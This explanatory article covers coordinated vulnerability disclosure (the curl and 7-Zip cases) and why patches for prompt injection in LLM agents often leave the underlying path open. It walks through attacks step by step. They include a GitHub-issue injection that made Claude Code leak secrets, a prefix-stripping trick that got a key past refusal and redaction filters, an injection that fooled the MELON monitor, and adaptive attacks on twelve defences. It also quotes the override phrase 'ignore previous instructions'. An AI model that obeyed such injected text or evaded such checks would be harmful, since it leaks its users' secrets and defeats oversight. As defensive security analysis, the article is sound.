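# Vulnerability disclosure and patching for flaws in AI systems

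## Software vulnerability disclosure and language-model agents

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. It is the usual way of handling software flaws. Since it opened in 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has mediated between the people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

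Keeping a flaw private is a compromise. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* argues that people who run a vulnerable product have a fair claim to know about it, but that announcing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists. The guide describes disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know it and when. The case continues until there is nothing left to do and nobody else to tell. It then reaches closure, the decision that the fix is good and the reported flaw needs no further work.

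People who find software vulnerabilities now also send vendors reports about agents. Agents are language models connected to tools, so their output causes actions such as reading files or sending requests. Vendors handle these reports through a process developed for ordinary programs.

### One bug from report to closure

curl is a free program for fetching and sending data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, sits inside many other applications. Someone who uses it to log in to servers can keep account names and passwords in a text file called .netrc. On 14 May 2026 Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research reported that curl could take the wrong password from that file. The mistake needed a particular request: a web address that names an account but gives no password, for a site where the file has no entry for that account but does have one for somebody else. curl could then use the other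 person's password, as the project explains in its advisory, curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026). An advisory is a vendor's public notice of a vulnerability, the versions affected and what users should do.

Rogers was both the finder and the reporter, since he told the vendor himself. The vendor is whoever made or maintains the product, paid or not, which here is the curl project. Everyone who runs curl is a deployer, the party that has to install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center also defines the role of coordinator, who helps when a finder can't get an answer or when a flaw affects many vendors. The curl advisory doesn't mention a coordinator. Rogers filed his report through HackerOne, a website for private reports between finders and vendors.

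The vendor's first job is to confirm the report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described how his team does this in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers were receiving three or four reports a week, and one of them replied within an hour on average. Most reports were not about security, and the team dismissed them or moved them to the public list of ordinary bugs. When a report had merit, the team tested code that reproduced the problem and worked out with the reporter exactly what triggered the bug and what it could lead to. The same discussion produced a first patch, partly to check that the team had understood the cause.

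A confirmed vulnerability then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The number identifies a public record of one known vulnerability in named products and versions, so a vendor, a Linux distributor and a company's security staff can be sure they mean the same bug. The CVE Program authorises certain organisations to issue numbers, and curl issues its own. OpenCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), shows that the project reserved the number on 19 May, five days after the report. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the vulnerability, and should name the fixed versions.

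The rules recommend identifying the type with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. A weakness is a general condition that can give rise to vulnerabilities, which are exploitable instances in particular products. The curl bug falls under CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials", as do bugs in unrelated programs.

The curl team rated the bug Low, the bottom of its four grades. Many organisations prefer a numerical score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability's technical severity from 0 to 10 and helps people with hundreds of bugs decide which to patch first. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, scores this bug 4.8 on its page *CVE-2026-8926*, which also shows a score of 9.1 from the CVE record. The two scorers disagreed about, among other things, whether an attacker would need some access beforehand and whether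 a user would have to do something first. The 9.1 presumably did not come from curl, because its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rejects CVSS as "a broken system" and leaves scoring to others.

One of those others is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. It takes published CVE records and adds severity scores, weakness types and lists of affected software that other programs can search. Its entry for the curl bug, *CVE-2026-8926 Detail* (2026), has the CWE-522 label but no severity score from NVD itself.

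Stefan Eissing wrote the patch. On 17 June the project warned the makers of open-source operating systems through a dedicated mailing list, so that they could prepare their own updates. On 24 June it released curl 8.21.0 and the advisory, which lists the affected versions (8.11.1 to 8.20.0). It advised users to upgrade, apply the patch to their own copy or stop keeping passwords in .netrc. The public CVE record followed nine days later, on 3 July. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since August, allow 72 hours. The project then normally closes the report on HackerOne and makes the whole exchange public.

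Many vendors also pay for reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025) explain in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that a bug bounty pays finders for valid reports, whereas a plain disclosure programme offers recognition and some protection from prosecution. In 2025 people who found flaws in curl could still claim a reward from an outside fund, but the project's current policy offers none. Under that policy, finders should report Low and Medium severity flaws in the public issue tracker, and only High and Critical ones are handled privately. By Stenberg's count, only two of about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities in five years or so had rated higher than Medium, so private handling should now be rare at curl.

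The disclosure of a flaw in 7-Zip, a file-compression program, followed the same routine, but with a coordinator between the researcher and the vendor. Ryota Shiga of GMO Flatt Security found that a specially made ZIP file could write outside the folder where the user unpacked it, and so run an attacker's code. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, handled the disclosure. Its notice, *7-Zip ZIP File Parsing Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), says the flaw was reported to the vendor on 2 May 2025, jointly published on 7 October, and fixed in version 25.00. That version had been available since July, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 7-Zip high-severity vulnerabilities expose systems to remote attackers*. For about three months, then, updating protected users from the flaw, but no public warning told them to do so. The delay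 is open to criticism, but it does not cast doubt on whether the flaw was fixed, since the notice names a version that contains the fix.

### What the routine takes for granted

Both cases went smoothly because the software had certain properties that nobody involved needed to think about. There are five of them:

1. The product has versions, so an advisory can separate affected copies from safe ones.
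2. Somebody other than the finder can reproduce the failure.
3. Engineers can locate the cause.
4. A change to the code removes that cause.
5. Users can tell whether they have the fix.

The curl bug meets these conditions about as well as any bug could. It affects a range of versions with a known first and last release. Anyone can reproduce it by running curl with a suitable .netrc file. The advisory identifies the single commit that introduced the error, and a later commit fixed it. Users can tell whether they are affected by checking their version of curl.

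Ordinary software does not always fit the assumptions either. The curl advisory warns that applications containing libcurl do not always disclose it, so many people cannot easily tell whether they have the fix. The CERT Coordination Center lists reports too vague to reproduce among the problems vendors normally face. An online service may have versions that only its operator can see. A vulnerability can also arise without a programming mistake. Under the CVE Program's rules, an old cryptographic algorithm can become a new vulnerability once faster computers can break it, even if the program has not changed.

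The disclosure process has some flexibility for such cases. The CERT guide calls a patch the ideal remedy but accepts others, and the CVE rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix exists. A missing assumption therefore need not stop the whole process, but it does disable particular steps. If a product has no visible versions, readers cannot learn from an advisory whether they are at risk. If nobody can reproduce the failure reliably, the vendor will struggle to confirm the report, and the reporter will later struggle to confirm the fix, which the CERT guide makes part of the reporter's job. The problem is worse if nobody can locate the cause, because engineers can then block only the symptoms they have seen and must partly guess whether the flaw is fixed.

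### Agents and the attacks on them

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. For example, an assistant might be able to read its owner's email and open web addresses. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the harness passes the request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that means "fetch the inbox". The harness recognises this as a tool call, checks that the assistant is allowed to read the inbox, fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then produces either another call or the finished summary. Its calls affect the mail server or the network only when the harness carries them out.

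Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker gives the text to the model themselves, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules and reveal its confidential instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. For example, an attacker could email the assistant's owner and include a request, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to find the latest password-reset code and open an address on the attacker's website with the code appended. If the owner asks for a summary and the model treats the attacker's request as an instruction, it produces the necessary tool calls, each of them within the assistant's permissions. The harness runs them, the attacker's server logs the code, and the owner may well still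 receive the summary.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a user who has been refused instructions for making a poison might ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains the procedure. The user is the attacker, and the rules that fail are the developer's rules about content. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the resulting action may be of a harmless kind, such as opening a web address, that breaks no content rule. A jailbreak concerns what the model will produce, while an injection concerns whose instructions it follows. One message can do both. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of its safety rules has performed a direct injection and a jailbreak, and an attacker can put a jailbreak's wording into an email.

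The email assistant has an injection path, a standing condition in which untrusted content reaches the model and can change what it does. One exploit route runs from the white-lettered email through the model to the opened web address. If the vendor blocks that route, an attacker might have the assistant send the code in a reply, or hide the request in an attachment. A vendor can usually block a route far more easily than it can close the path, because the owner's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text.

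Suppose the vendor gives the harness a list of approved websites, and a finder discovers that the harness compares only the beginning of each address, so an attacker can choose an address that passes the check. This bug is similar to those in curl. Engineers can reproduce it, correct the comparison and ship a new version of the harness. Suppose instead that the comparison is sound, and the finder reports that the model obeyed a hidden request in six attempts out of ten. The vendor has no faulty line of code to look for, and if the model doesn't obey the request in the next ten attempts, it is unclear what that proves. Identifying the product also takes more care. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, point out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and reaches users through a website, a programming interface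 and other companies' products. A developer needs those details to fix a flaw, yet most of the reporting forms they examined have a standard field only for the model's name.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter, and Piao and colleagues describe two views. The first is that flaws in models may need their own disclosure policies, because conventional programs follow explicit instructions written by people while models follow probabilistic rules learned from data. The second is that only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. The second view is persuasive about whether a leak should be reported, but it gives little help to the engineer who must fix it, and it fits jailbreaks poorly because a jailbreak may leak nothing. The word "flaw" is useful here because it covers any condition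 that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not a vendor or a CVE record would classify it as a vulnerability. The faulty address check, the obeyed email and the poison recipe are all flaws in this sense, but they have little else in common. Which of the five assumptions hold for agents, and for which flaws?

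## Why a patch can leave the injection path open

A code change may not remove the cause of a prompt injection flaw. An attack on an agent has four stages: untrusted content enters the model's input, the model treats some of it as an instruction, the harness runs a tool call, and data gets out or some other harmful action takes effect. A vendor can patch any of these stages and truthfully report that the finder's exploit no longer works, but the injection path may still be open, depending on what the patch changed.

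### The four stages of an attack

Take the email assistant again, and the white-lettered email that tries to steal a password-reset code.

At the first stage, the vendor can control what reaches the model. It might strip out text that human readers can't see, run a detector over each message, or keep strangers' emails away from the assistant. Stripping hidden text removes the white letters, but the attacker can put the same request in a newsletter in black text. Keeping out strangers' emails works much better, if the owner can accept an assistant that ignores them, but instructions can still arrive through the other things the assistant reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages among the places where a browser agent may encounter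 hostile instructions.

At the second stage, the vendor can try to make the model less likely to follow instructions from strangers. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. It trained another model to write injections. That model could test each draft on a simulation of the agent, see how the agent had reasoned, and revise. One injection, in an email, told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained the agent against attacks found this way and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. Such a patch can help with every source and every tool at once, but it only makes the agent less likely to obey an injection, and no line of code prevents the agent from doing so.

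At the third stage, the harness can refuse a tool call or ask the user to confirm it. These checks are ordinary software and can be exact. But the harness can't reliably determine whether a call serves the user or an attacker, and an attacker may want an action that the user often wants too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built test attacks of this kind in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A permission rule that stopped the agent from marking messages as read would also block it from doing so when the user wants the inbox tidied.

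At the fourth stage, the vendor can restrict where data goes, for example with a list of approved websites. If the harness enforces the list correctly, the code cannot reach the attacker's website, however persuasive the email was, but a reply might still contain the code. The list also doesn't prevent actions that send no data out, such as deleting the owner's files.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This assumes the layers are cleanly separate, which may not be true in a real product. But it does hold for the email assistant, where a vendor who tests the list of approved websites learns nothing about whether the model still follows instructions from strangers.

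### SQL injection and the single stream of tokens

Web developers have mostly solved a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting the name a visitor types into a query, between quotation marks. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command.

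The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a query with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database has already parsed the command when the name arrives, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if it is SQL. This one change protects the query against any input a visitor could type into that field, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

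A language model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only from examples.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known statement of this difference, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. He argues that experienced security staff misjudge prompt injection because the name suggests a familiar problem. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or highlight which text is data, but he regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology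 lacks.

David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a program with special privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, using safeguards that do not rely on a model, and to reconsider any use where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He is especially wary of filters for known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

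The argument shows convincingly that nobody can guarantee a model will treat an email as data, because nobody can inspect the model and confirm it, as a programmer can for a parameterised query. It is less convincing as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed, which has to be measured. A model without a built-in boundary between data and instructions might still learn to ignore embedded instructions so consistently that failures became very rare, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" injection will never be properly mitigated.

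SQL injection also shows that developers don't automatically adopt a complete remedy. David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that depended on SQL had dealt with the risk, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches and leaks. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course, but without an equally good remedy at the end.

### Counting exploit routes

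Suppose an agent reads untrusted emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and web pages, and can send information out by email, by opening a web address or by posting in a chat. If any of the four inputs can make the agent use any of the three channels, an attacker has 4 × 3 = 12 routes for stealing data.

A finder now shows that a shared document can make the agent leak a file through a web address. The vendor has several options:

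| Change | Routes left for stealing data |
|---|---|
| Block web addresses only when the agent has read a shared document | 11 |
| Remove the agent's ability to open web addresses | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Remove all three outward channels | 0 |

Each change stops the reported exploit, so all three pass a test that only repeats the finder's steps. The last one does fix data theft, but it leaves the injection path open. The agent still reads the same four kinds of content, and the model is as likely as before to follow instructions in them. An injected instruction can still make it delete documents, decline meetings or hide a deadline.

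The count is right only if every pairing works, so it may overstate the attacker's choices. It also treats the routes as separate problems, but often they are not, because an attacker who has wording that gets past the model can reuse it on an open route when another is blocked. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, which presented the conversation as a simulated environment with a fake control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against nine different models.

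### A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100

The vendor might leave all the channels in place and add a filter instead. Let the filter stop 99% of attempts, and let each attempt be independent of the others. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. So the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Against a filter that blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A filter that blocks 99.9% lowers the chance of a success in 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%. But the chance returns to 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, which is not a large number of emails.

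After a reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The rate may differ for other techniques.

The formula simplifies by assuming that attempts are independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one email 100 times works no better than sending it once. Some tasks are also harder to hijack than others, so early successes come from the easy tasks and later attempts are left with the harder ones. Both effects make the formula overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the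 time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

An adaptive attacker studies the defence, watches what each attempt does and uses the result to adjust the next one, so the chance of success rises as the attempts go on. Once the attacker finds wording that the filter misses, the 99% figure no longer applies to their attempts.

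If a model obeyed a hidden request in six out of ten attempts before a patch, and the patch changed nothing, the chance of ten refusals in a row afterwards would be about one in ten thousand. After ten refusals, the vendor can fairly conclude that something changed for that wording, but the refusals are no evidence about any other wording. Attacks that work less reliably need more retests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many did not work a second time, so a single failed rerun is poor evidence of a fix.

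### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks chosen and adjusted for each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

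All the attacks repeatedly proposed text, scored the results, and kept and changed the best candidates. In one version, a language model rewrote promising attacks, with up to 800 tries at each target. In another, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting closer to success. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose replacement tokens, and the researchers needed it for only one defence. In the last, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

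| Type of defence | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more; PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

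StruQ, short for "structured queries", is the closest of these to the SQL remedy. It trains a model to follow instructions in one part of the input and to treat the other part as data. The attacking model got round this by writing text in the data part that looked like a system-level instruction. The language model followed that text, whereas a database would have stored it as a customer name.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same content. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON flags the content as containing an injection. The successful attacks exploited this design by adding a note asking any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the injected instructions. The agent then did not repeat the malicious tool calls in the second run, so MELON did not detect the injection.

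MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting. Fixed tests can therefore be very misleading, and a vendor who tests a patch only against the finder's original exploit is relying on a very small one.

These results show that a determined attacker could beat the defences. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors could see the detector's confidence score. Even under these conditions, some defences reduced the attacks' success rate. Spotlighting cut the automated search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. PIGuard cut it against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. In one of the human contests, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning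 mode succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it.

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack beats it. That standard is sensible for deciding whether a flaw has been fixed, but too strict for deciding whether to install a defence. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also excluded designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted content, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios. Their findings are therefore not evidence against defences that limit what the agent can do.

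### Measurements on newer models

Models have improved since then, some a great deal. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, most of them released in 2025. To count as a success, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

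Only half a percent of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that was enough to break 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds at least once. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, they could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

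Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections, in which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate Anthropic test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, and The Decoder ran the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

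This is the strongest evidence against the pessimists, and it shows at least that training can change the model's behaviour a lot, but it does not yet show that the injection path is closed. If each scenario was one independent trial, 129 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The benchmark behind the other figures used 1,130 attack patterns in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and existing attacks are easier to resist than new ones written specifically for Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues explain that fixed tests quickly go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that Gray Swan has repeated its public competition several times in 2026.

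The result also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it worked in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Added safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. An advisory saying that this version "resists prompt injection" would be accurate for the coding environment but not for the graphical interface.

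Different tests of the same model also give different results. Claude Sonnet 5 had an attack success rate of 5.9% within 15 attempts on the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that draft compliance documents, found an average rate of 10.7%. In that study, attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so other kinds of injected text must have succeeded much more often. Across a larger group of models, *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when a rule-based check did.

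Upgrading to the latest version, the normal advice for a software flaw, is not always safe advice for a model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated jailbreaks against three Anthropic models. The two methods used against all three succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.8% on the older Opus 4.8, and 8.2% on the newest, Fable 5.1. Part of the gap may come from Franco's use of a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request in cipher, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against the two models they were tested on, while an attacker that adapted its prompts through a branching search succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time against all three. Franco tested jailbreaks, not indirect injections, but Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

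### What the impossibility proofs establish

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can be complete. The most cited attempt is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Resilient Cyber dates the peer-reviewed version, in *IEEE Security and Privacy*, to June 2026.

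Vassilev considers a checker, written C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. His main theorem holds that for any checker there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p, which means that no proof will ever get the checker to confirm it. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
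2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt and every proof until the checker confirms one, and outputs that prompt.
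4. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is shorter than n, yet it has output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

Vassilev's proof, as written, supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker fails on is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and the paper does little to connect the two. A policy of blocking every prompt would be impractical, but it would let no harmful ones through.

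A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones is possible in principle but would be far too long to be practical. One branch of the proof also fails to establish the theorem's claim, because it counts a false statement as the "truth" that escapes the checker.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) clarifies the trade-off by examining guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a given program. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that when danger is defined by what a program does, no guardrail can be both, because it would have to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. It also proves that no finite blacklist is sound. A guardrail can still be sound if it blocks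 some harmless programs as well. In the example of the 12 routes, removing all three outward channels is such a guardrail, because it also blocks the owner's legitimate messages.

None of these theorems gives a success rate for attacks. They are equally consistent with a filter that fails once in a billion attempts and one that fails every other time. Vassilev points out that his proofs don't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and that a new rule makes their task harder because it may stop prompts that used to succeed. He recommends searching continually for new attacks and updating the policy to cover them. Patching is therefore still worthwhile, even though the theorems are a reason to distrust any claim of complete protection.

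### Developers on whether injection can be solved

OpenAI's position is close to the NCSC's. In its December 2025 account of the Atlas update, it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. It added that the problem's nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult, meaning guarantees that something cannot happen rather than evidence that it seldom does. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do and train against them quickly, so that exploitation becomes steadily harder. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow tasks, which suggests that the update did not remove the cause.

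Anthropic similarly wrote in June 2026 that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, according to Resilient Cyber. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company still considers a 1% injection success rate for an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk.

These statements are more believable than most claims companies make about their own products, because they concede a weakness. They may also be convenient, since a vendor that calls a problem permanent has an excuse for leaving a particular flaw unfixed. Anthropic's later results for Opus 5 do not contradict them, because a company can reduce the attack success rate to a fraction of a percent and still be unable to promise that the next malicious email will fail.

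## Agents that were patched and broken again

In the first half of 2026, researchers repeatedly found ways to steal secrets through the GitHub integration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic repeatedly patched it. Several of the researchers published detailed accounts, so we can trace which fixes lasted and which only led the next researcher to another route.

GitHub is a website where programmers keep and share code. Each project has a repository, and anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on a public one. The owners can set GitHub to respond by automatically running tasks on a temporary computer called a runner. Anthropic's GitHub Action puts Claude Code on the runner, where it sorts issues, reviews changes or writes code. The runner usually also holds secrets, such as the key that Claude usage is billed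 to and tokens that allow changes to the repository. Programs receive these secrets as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

### The January report

By default, only people with write access, meaning permission to change the repository, could set the action to work. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) how he got round this rule. The action let through any GitHub App, a program with its own GitHub account, on the assumption that the repository's owners had installed it. But anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues on public repositories where nobody has installed it. The attack went as follows:

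1. The attacker registers an app and uses it to open an issue on the target repository.
2. The action accepts the app and starts Claude.
3. The issue imitates an error message, followed by instructions for recovering from the error, and Claude follows them.
4. Claude reads a system file that lists its environment variables and copies the contents into the issue, where the attacker can see them.
5. The attacker exchanges the stolen credentials for a token that can change the repository's code.

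Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have planted code there that every project using the action would then run.

RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. One of the action's two modes already checked that a human had triggered the action, and Anthropic added the same check to the other mode. As with curl, engineers found the cause and removed it with a few lines of code. None of the later attacks RyotaK describes bypasses that check.

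According to a report on 17 January, Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues switched off the rule that only users with write access could start Claude, so anybody could start it by opening an issue. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, but many projects had copied the example. The action also published a summary of Claude's work on a public page, and an injected instruction could make Claude include a token in it. An attacker could use that token to edit other people's issues. They could then wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help with an issue, change the text before Claude fetched it, and take over the repository.

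Anthropic turned the public summary off by default. RyotaK pointed out that secrets could still leak through a command for viewing issues, because it also accepted full web addresses, which can contain secrets. Anthropic put the command inside a script that accepts only an issue number. It also stripped secrets from the environment of the programs that Claude starts, and made the action ignore issues edited after the trigger. The rounds of fixes and bypasses ran from February to April, and version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes.

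Criminals were using the same technique by then. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar configuration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent. They stole a token for publishing Cline and released a version that installed a second agent on about 4,000 developers' computers in eight hours, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*.

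RyotaK still advises projects not to let strangers trigger the action, because he considers Claude Code's permission system too fragile for untrusted input. By his own count, he has reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass that system and run commands. The count covers all of Claude Code, not only the GitHub integration.

### Another way to the same file

Removing secrets from the programs that Claude starts protects those secrets from shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system runs. But Claude Code's Read tool opens files from within the main process, which still had the secrets. Microsoft (2026) found this gap after noticing injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker put the instructions in a comment that a browser does not display but the model reads in the raw text.

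Microsoft's researchers tested the action with the stripping switched on. Their injected text had Claude open the same system file that RyotaK had used, this time with the Read tool. Claude tends to refuse to print anything it recognises as a key, and GitHub blanks out strings that match known key formats. The researchers described the task as a compliance review and had Claude drop the key's standard opening characters before printing it. Neither safeguard recognised the shortened key, and an attacker could put the missing characters back.

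Microsoft reported this on 29 April. On 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, in which the Read tool refuses to open some sensitive system files. The January and April attacks started from the same kind of input and read the same file, but the April attack used a different tool, which Anthropic's earlier protection did not cover.

### Meged's three rounds

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, broke the action three times in its default configuration on Anthropic's own repository. Each time, the attacker's text entered through an issue. He found each new flaw after Anthropic had patched the previous one, according to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. He presented all three flaws in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference.

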